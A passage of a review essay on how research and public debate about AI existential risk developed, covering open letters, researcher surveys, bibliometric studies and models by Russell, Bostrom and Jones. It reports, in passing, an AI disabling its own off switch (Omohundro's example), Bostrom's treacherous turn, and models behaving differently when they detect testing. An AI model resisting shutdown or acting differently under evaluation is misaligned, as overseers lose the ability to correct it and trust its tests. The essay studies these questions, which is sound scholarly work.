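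Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published a long review of the proposed solutions in the journal *Physica Scripta* at about the same time. They sorted the proposals into things society could do, external constraints on a machine, and ways of designing it to be safe. Their classification included Joy's relinquishment and Vinge's amplified humans, alongside regulation and doing nothing. However, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note, Sotala and Yampolskiy found a debate dominated by blogs, books and commentaries that had not been peer reviewed.

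### The sceptics sign a letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Thousands of people eventually signed it. The early signatories included Russell, Norvig, the founders of DeepMind, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, also signed.

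They had not necessarily changed their minds about the singularity, because the letter did not mention it. It did not mention extinction either. The signatories wrote that AI might help end disease and poverty, and called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. A longer document attached to the letter divided this research into four questions:

- Verification: did the engineers build the system correctly?
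- Validity: did they build the right system, or one that meets its specification and still does harm?
- Security: can anybody tamper with it?
- Control: if something is wrong with it, can people still fix it?

The AAAI panel had already recommended some of this work. By Entman's standard, the letter mostly frames AI as an opportunity and adds a research programme, though newspapers tended to report it as a warning about killer machines. The opportunity framing probably explains why so many respected people signed it, since even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could do so.

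In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers, Russell compared the standard model of AI to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. He proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

The uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's action has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the owner 10 points. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action first, and the owner knows what is good and switches it off only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone,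 unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which had a reason to disable its own.

The incentive disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, because then the owner's decision can't improve anything. A robot that is certain and wrong would be as dangerous as before. The example also assumes that the owner makes good decisions. A robot that thinks its owner is often mistaken may prefer to act alone. Russell's proposal therefore replaces the problem of stating a goal with that of keeping a machine uncertain in the right way, which he thought was easier but admitted was unsolved.

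### Extinction as a public policy question

The tone changed in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Bareis and colleagues, the letter raised the possibility of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, were among the signatories.

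In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The May statement was more alarming than the March letter but called for less. Its signatories named a danger and compared it with others but gave no cause or remedy, so people racing to build more powerful systems could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop. Within months, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

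That spring, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, and that he no longer thought so. He had mainly changed his mind about how plausible such machines were. He had not previously argued that they would be harmless.

Critics of the 2023 statements objected that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harm AI is already doing, such as concentrating power in a few companies and helping the police monitor vulnerable groups. Others thought the danger negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI ranging from 99 percent, by Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

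In May 2024, *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Kahneman and twenty-one others. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that can act on their own, that nobody yet knew how to make them reliably safe, and that the worst result could be an irreversible loss of control and even human extinction. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities. They acknowledged that researchers did not agree on how to manage the risks.

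The International AI Safety Reports are more cautious because Bengio, who chaired them, had to represent a much wider range of opinion. Governments commissioned them at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full report, published in January 2025, and an advisory panel included nominees from thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and lists loss of control as a malfunction. The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but they disagreed about whether it might happen within several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

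In the second report, published in February 2026, Bengio and more than a hundred experts kept the same three categories and still found disagreement about loss of control. But they reported that AI models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This ability was one of the conditions for Bostrom's treacherous turn. It does not by itself show that a model has a hidden goal, but it makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

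Some of the academic writing on existential risk from AI was weak, even though *Science* and governments had accepted the subject. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on it and found bold claims with little support. Many of the articles connect the loss of control with machines becoming conscious or self-aware, which Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments don't require. The review may make the field look weaker than it is, because Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They would have missed technical papers that study how machines come to have the wrong goals but don't use those phrases.

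In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but so did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatures are therefore better evidence of how far the worry had spread outside universities than of what academics thought.

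The following summer, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, made their own appeal in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They began with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", then warned that once AI automates AI research, progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

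That is very nearly what Good and Vinge described, but the word "singularity" does not appear. It is also missing from both 2023 statements and from the 2025 call for a ban. By September 2026, "loss of control" had become a common name for the danger. That month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

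### Did researchers change their minds?

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, so surveys are a better guide to how common a view is among ordinary researchers. In the earliest relevant survey, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. One question asked about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that many researchers already took the danger seriously twenty years before Vinge's paper.

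*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in the questionnaire because such terms would associate it with particular groups or opinions.

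On average, respondents put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18 percent. But about two-thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they were much more worried than the rest. The average was 24 percent among participants at two conferences on AGI, but only 8 percent among the most-cited AI researchers and 6 percent among members of the Greek AI association. Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether people like him had skewed the results by staying away, Müller and Bostrom pressed twenty-eight non-respondents for answers, but only three replied.

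The researcher Katja Grace and several colleagues have since run larger surveys. They write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, which avoids the problem of conference guests. They ask a very similar question, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst outcome, but their definition of the machines is more demanding: they must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

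| Survey | Number of respondents | Response rate | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all four groups | 170 | 31% | mean 18% |
| 2012–13, most-cited authors only | 29 | 29% | mean 8% |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | median 5%, mean 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The mean was 8 percent among the most-cited authors in 2013 and 9 percent among thousands of researchers ten years later. This comparison is rough because the populations and definitions differ, but it shows no sign of growing alarm. The mean fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and both public statements appeared between them.

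*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey also answered one of three more direct questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent, the same as in 2022. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent, also unchanged. The third group estimated the probability that AI would cause such an outcome within a hundred years, and their median was 5 percent.

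These answers are not quite consistent, because failing to control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, and the specific scenario evidently seemed more probable than the general one. The numbers are therefore rough expressions of concern rather than careful forecasts. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked for them. AI researchers are also not especially good at predicting progress in their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to take about twenty-two years to prove theorems publishable in the best mathematics journals, but it took about three.

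Researchers did change their views on timing and on the value of safety research. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but then dropped to 2047 in a single year. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that 48 percent of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. By 2023 the figure was 70 percent, only slightly higher than in 2022. Grace and colleagues completed the 2022 survey that summer, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release.

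The surveys suggest that researchers came to see superhuman AI as nearer and safety research as more worthwhile, without becoming more pessimistic about the outcome. In 2023, 68 percent still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists hides much of what they think.

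### Is a 5 percent risk the same as a worry?

Headlines about a 5 percent chance of extinction drew immediate objections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm. People worried about AI might, for instance, have been keener to answer. Grace replied in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. More persuasively, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent, so committed worriers can't be producing that result.

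Another objection is that asking researchers for a probability leads them to produce one they didn't already have in mind. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 9 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

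O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is larger than Grace's but probably less representative. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everybody who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people they analysed are about 4 percent of those they invited. They also asked about a single greatest worry, so the answers leave out lesser ones. Somebody who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5 percent chance might well name misinformation.

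O'Donovan and colleagues show that catastrophic risk was far from the main concern of most AI researchers in 2024, even though it had become a mainstream subject and the field's most famous scientists were writing about it in *Science*. They also conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but this goes too far, because they did not ask how likely superintelligence was.

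Many researchers also accept the conclusion without knowing the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. That concept is a main step in the published arguments, so those arguments are unlikely to have persuaded the experts who had never heard of it.

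Opinion may have shifted more sharply since then. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The first survey asked about optimism and the second about policy, so comparing them does not measure the size of any change. If later surveys that repeat Grace's questions also find a majority for slowing down, they will be the first good evidence that ordinary researchers, not just famous ones, have become more alarmed.

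## Has the opportunity framing survived?

The opportunity framing has survived, but the scholars and inventors who use it now usually discuss the danger too. Kurzweil still promises that humans will merge with machines, but he also devotes a chapter to what could go wrong. Bostrom has written a book about a future in which superintelligence goes well, and a paper arguing that waiting for it would also lead to deaths. Economists have built models that include both economic growth and the risk of extinction.

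### Kurzweil's sequel

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his earlier books' predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean people merging with AI by expanding their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud". He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which works out to a doubling roughly every sixteen months.

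In Kurzweil's book, the chapter "Peril" takes up twenty pages near the end, while "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" takes up eighty-four. But the book discusses the danger from AI more specifically than the page count suggests. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Kurzweil distinguished three risks: people may misuse an AI that works as intended, programmers may give it instructions that do not match their aims, or it may learn harmful ways of reaching its goal. Alignment researchers call the last two outer and inner misalignment, so he had evidently followed their work.

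In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) admitted that people would not be able to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explained them. He still thought people should be "cautiously optimistic", and saw a "moral imperative" to realise the benefits while reducing the danger. One reason was that every step towards superintelligence needs buyers, so developers have strong incentives to make it useful. Another was that AI will share our values because "it will *be* us".

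Both reasons are weak. Kurzweil himself warned that military rivals might neglect safety in a race to superintelligence, and militaries are also buyers. The merger would come too late on his own timetable, because he expected human-level machines by 2029 but brain-computer links to begin only in the 2030s, leaving some years in which powerful AI would be separate from us.

Scholarly reviewers mostly worried about other things. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a review essay in a philosophy journal, Sarosiek (2025) complained that Kurzweil had not explained why earlier predictions failed. She called his faith in progress a "secular eschatology". Fisher and Severini had similarly found in his older work a belief that the universe has a built-in purpose. Sarosiek also argued that death gives life its meaning, that the rich might keep the best enhancements for themselves,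 and that governments could spy on minds connected to computers. She did not mention extinction. Her claim that AI models lack commonsense reasoning now looks outdated, but her concerns about power and access do not depend on it.

Mercer, a scholar of religion, reviewed the book more warmly. He asked whether engineers were creating "God" or "Devil" in the laboratory. He also noted Kurzweil's response to worries about inequality, that new technologies start out expensive and then get cheaper. Three reviews are a small sample, but they suggest that critics can reject Kurzweil's optimism without sharing Bostrom's fears.

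### Bostrom on a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) turned to the benefits of superintelligence. He imagined that people build it safely, govern it well and share the wealth. Human work would then serve no practical purpose, a condition he called "post-instrumentality". He asked what people would do with their time.

The philosopher Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explained that Bostrom separates two problems. The shallower one is losing one's job, which a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely solve. The deeper problem is that machines would make even private effort unnecessary. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and a machine could edit a new language into your brain, so there would be no practical reason to go for a run or to study.

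Bostrom was fairly optimistic about this too. He thought such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could set people challenges requiring their own effort. He also considered the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which would be impossible if human effort made no difference. Bostrom suggested that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough to make a life meaningful. Hammerton found the discussion rich but inconclusive, because Bostrom neither defended his theory of meaning against its rivals nor said how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

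The book begins by assuming that people have solved the problems *Superintelligence* raised, so it does not retract that work. It is hopeful about the future that would follow but says little about how likely people are to reach it.

### Russian roulette or surgery?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejected the comparison with Russian roulette and compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon.

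The simplest version of his argument has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumed that people alive today have an average of forty years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

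(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only twenty years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

In practice people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. Bostrom's best delay is

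t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth every year. A year's wait then lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so about 2 percent of people die because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is over nine years, and with 5 percent there should be no delay.

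The 97 percent limit depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. On Bostrom's assumptions, discounting future years by 3 percent annually lowers it to about 44 percent. The limit also depends on whether 1,400 years of life are thirty-five times as good as forty. Bostrom noted that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. He therefore tried a version in which each additional year is worth a little less, and the best delays became somewhat longer.

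He also expected safety research to speed up once researchers could study the actual system, so he recommended developing AGI quickly and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He warned that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had also counted future generations and was far more willing to accept delay, so the 2026 paper reflects a change in whose interests he emphasises more than a change in his beliefs. When he posted it on a discussion forum, he cautioned that other important factors would affect the best date, and that the companion analysis for future generations might never be done.

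In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström called the paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", which he found abhorrent. The label fits the years before AGI, which Bostrom would often shorten, but not the pause afterwards. The surgery comparison has a more basic problem, because a patient consents to an operation and bears the risk alone, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people. Bostrom accepted that these people's interests differ, since somebody old or ill should prefer an earlier launch than somebody young and comfortable. He also conceded that if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting fifty years might make sense.

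### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had earlier asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for higher living standards. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper, cited Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the danger. A leading economics journal published it the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

In the simpler of his two models, a society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everybody. If consumption per person starts at c₀, it is c₀e^(gT) after T years, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

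The choice depends largely on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and no amount of consumption can raise a person's wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

Jones also needed to put a value on being alive. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times average annual consumption. This ratio, which he called v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each additional purchase.

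Another year of AI brings growth of g and an expected loss of life worth δ × v, so society should keep running the AI until v reaches g/δ. Jones set g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, which he called illustrative. With those numbers, the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10.

- If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when consumption is fifty-five times its starting level, which takes forty years. Over that time the risk of extinction adds up to 33 percent.
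- If γ is 2, v equals 7(c/c₀) − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57 percent, after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4 percent.

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore accept very different risks because they disagree about how much a rich society gains from getting richer. The answer also depends on the facts. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should switch the machine on in either case.

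In the second model, the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones also considered an AI that halves the death rate and a literal singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
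| 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, infinite wealth is hardly better than rapid growth, because people are already fairly close to the most utility that wealth can provide. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both mean more years of life, so a lower death rate can directly offset a higher risk of extinction. This is why Bostrom, whose imagined patients gain more than a thousand years, could accept risks that look reckless in most of Jones's cases.

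Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and a lower discount rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones acknowledged that he had left out spending on safety and the option of delaying until the risk falls. He also treated a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. Houlden later found a coding error, and the corrected results support a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

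Jones's model has a single planner, with no rival companies or countries to race against. The planner also knows the risk, whereas real estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. The model leaves out outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Its numbers are therefore no guide to policy, but the model does show where people who weigh the same benefits and dangers can disagree.

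### Would automation make growth explode?

Jones's 10 percent growth is controversial, since American output per person has grown about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. A 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu makes one of the fullest cases among the papers he cited that faster growth is possible. They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as today.

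Their main argument starts from the fact that everybody can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines and also has more ideas, its output more than doubles. For much of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more computers, each of which would be an additional worker or researcher.

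Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They treated the difficulty of aligning AI, the central problem of the risk literature, as one of the nine objections, a possible reason why explosive growth might not happen.

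The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus was more sceptical in his 2021 article "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" He thought the answer depended mainly on how easily computing can replace other things people buy and use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing makes up 10 percent of the economy and improves by 50 percent a year, while everything else improves by 1 percent. Overall growth is then about 6 percent. If computing can replace most other things, its share rises, and at half of the economy growth exceeds 25 percent. If it can't, people spend a shrinking share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and at 1 percent of the economy growth is only about 1.5 percent. Farming similarly became much more productive but shrank to a small part of rich economies.

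Nordhaus looked for signs of accelerating growth in economic data and concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an explosion by then. They are much weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly any job, the case Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind, because his data included no such machines. Neither paper establishes whether explosive growth would be good for people, since an economy could grow very fast while its owners, or its machines, kept most of the proceeds.

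### The company essays

The most optimistic promises now come from the heads of AI companies. In his 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". He expected abundant intelligence and energy to transform ordinary life within about a decade, but wanted to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

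Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoided both "singularity" and "AGI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), partly because he disliked their science fiction associations. He predicted that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, and described possible gains in mental health, poverty, government and work. He said he usually talked about risks because they stood between humanity and a very good future, which is close to Bostrom's earlier reason for caution.

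These essays show that the hopeful wording is thriving, but they are not evidence of what scholars think, because both men run companies that raise money on the strength of such forecasts. Scholars do sometimes draw on such essays, however. Bostrom cited Amodei's essay, along with a 1999 book on nanomedicine and his own *Superintelligence*, when he wrote that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. These sources are weak support for the 1,400-year lifespan that his 97 percent figure depends on.

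## What do publication counts, citations and keywords show?

Close reading of Bostrom or Kurzweil can't show how typical their views were, so researchers have tried to map the wider literature by counting publications, comparing reference lists and sorting keywords. Their counts leave little doubt that scholars now write far more about existential risk and AI safety than they did in 2010. The evidence that fear has replaced hope is much weaker, because most of these researchers began by searching for words such as "risk" and "safety".

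### Existential risk in the catalogues

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews 1,105 documents from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications. A global catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a large fraction of humanity dies, and an existential risk is the most extreme kind. A search in July 2024 for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had it, full text returned 3,437 documents. The review excludes those that were off the subject or shared too few references with the rest.

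The number of documents published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an increase of roughly 23 percent a year. About a quarter of each year's documents are mainly about AI, which would be around forty in 2023. Each topic's share has stayed fairly similar since 2010, so papers on AI multiplied about as fast as papers on other catastrophes.

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents into ten clusters by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar when their reference lists overlap. They used fractional counting because a simple count of shared references would exaggerate the similarity of papers that cite the same famous book. Each shared reference adds 1/n to the link between two papers, where n is the number of times documents in the dataset cite that reference.

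If papers A and B both cite an obscure article that is cited 4 times in the dataset, that adds 1/4 to the link between them. If papers A and C both cite a famous book that is cited 100 times, that adds only 1/100, so they would need to share twenty-five such references to match the link between A and B. Rarely cited works count for more because two authors who cite the same obscure article are probably working on the same problem, whereas many authors cite a book like *Superintelligence* whatever they are working on.

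Bibliographic coupling doesn't measure what authors say about the works they cite, so a paper predicting extinction and a paper rejecting that prediction will be strongly linked if they cite the same sources. Most documents in the AI cluster examine dangers, but the cluster also includes Müller and Cannon's criticism of the argument for existential risk, and papers on benefits such as better data analysis.

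AI and transhumanism form separate clusters, but this alone doesn't show that research on AI risk has left its transhumanist origins behind. Much of the transhumanism cluster is about "moral enhancement", or altering people biologically so that they behave better, which the philosophers Persson and Savulescu proposed partly as a protection against global catastrophes. Papers on that subject would cite different works from papers on AI even if transhumanists had written both. The AI cluster also shares many references with a cluster of foundational texts, which includes Bostrom's *Existential Risks* and *Astronomical Waste*. Scholars of AI risk therefore still draw on the same literature as those early papers, which expressed hopes for a posthuman future.

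The search returned many irrelevant documents because "existential risk" can also mean a threat to one patient or one industry, so Jehn and colleagues voted on which clusters to exclude. The clusters also left out relevant work. About half of the documents had no connection to the main group, sometimes because OpenAlex had incorrect or missing reference lists. Jehn and colleagues checked these unconnected documents by hand and found a well-known 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk from AI at 5 percent, and a critique of Bostrom and Yudkowsky by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel.

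### Eighty-one papers on AI and extinction

Bareis and colleagues examined a smaller set of papers more closely. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. The main part of their search, with the punctuation tidied up, was:

("existential risk\*" OR "catastrophic\* risk\*" OR "human extinction") AND ("artificial intelligence" OR ai)

The search also matched papers containing "uncontroll\*" (the asterisk stands for any ending) or "rogue" immediately before "artificial intelligence" or "ai". Scopus returned 159 papers and Web of Science 74, for a total of 233. Removing duplicates left 188, reading the abstracts left 110, and reading the full articles left 81.

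Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with people. They refer to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or to victories over human champions at chess and Go. They seldom define AGI clearly. Bareis and colleagues noticed that authors tend to switch from "AI" to "AGI" or "singularity" when they start discussing machine consciousness. The word "singularity" therefore still appears in the risk literature, often in its most speculative passages.

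Authors also often give dates or probabilities for AI and its effects. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Turchin gives a 5 percent chance of AGI within a few years. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Several papers rely on the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, but the 2023 survey's date for human-level AI is fourteen years earlier.

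Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make speculation look objective. The complaint is fair when an author hasn't derived the number from anything. But readers given a number know what they would be disagreeing with, whereas "a serious risk" could mean 0.05 percent to one author and 50 percent to another.

Risk analysts usually define a risk as the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In much of this literature the loss is humanity's entire future, so even a tiny probability can make the risk seem overwhelming. Some authors also expect the danger to arrive without warning, such as Torres, who writes that AGI might be only "a momentary flash" between weaker systems and superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues complain that hardly anybody discusses the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which such a system would depend. Exceptions include Thorstad, with his argument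 about bottlenecks, and Leggett, who compares uncontrollable AI with a market economy that, in his view, already manipulates people better than any person could.

Not all of the 81 papers express alarm. Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis, and Hyde calls moral concern for what happens a million years from now "utter folly". Lavazza and Vilaça's paper is harder to classify. It proposes making humanoid robots as "heirs" that could preserve what is best in humanity if humans die out. Bareis and colleagues include it among papers on existential risk, while Jehn and colleagues place it in the transhumanism cluster. Its title is about human extinction, but its remedy closely resembles what Moravec hoped for in 1988.

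### Who counts as an AI safety researcher?

Other researchers have counted work on "AI safety", a term that covers much more than superintelligence. Juric, Sandic and Brcic made one of the first such counts in *AI safety* (2020), covering 1985 to 2019. They defined the field as research on techniques for building AI that benefits humans, and divided it into technical safety, ethics and policy. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant.

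They found strong growth since 2015, mostly from research on making AI systems interpretable or explainable. A paper could count as explainability research if it contained "machine learning" and "explainable", so a method for explaining a bank's credit decisions would qualify. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and one of the most common keywords was "decision trees", a simple and fairly transparent kind of model.

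In Juric and colleagues' study, superintelligence was a small part of the AI ethics category. They searched for "superintelligence" together with "risk", but counted the results with papers containing "machine ethics", "friendly AI" or "AI ethics". Their graph of AI ethics can't show how much of its growth came from fear of superintelligence. Their search for value alignment, which they considered the most important part of the field in the long run, required the word "ethics" and would have missed a purely technical alignment paper without it.

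*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a much simpler search, looking in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. It analysed 608 documents published up to June 2025, including 2 from 2016, 45 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. It defined safety as ensuring that AI systems work as intended and pose minimal risk to people or the planet, which would cover both a faulty medical program and a rogue superintelligence.

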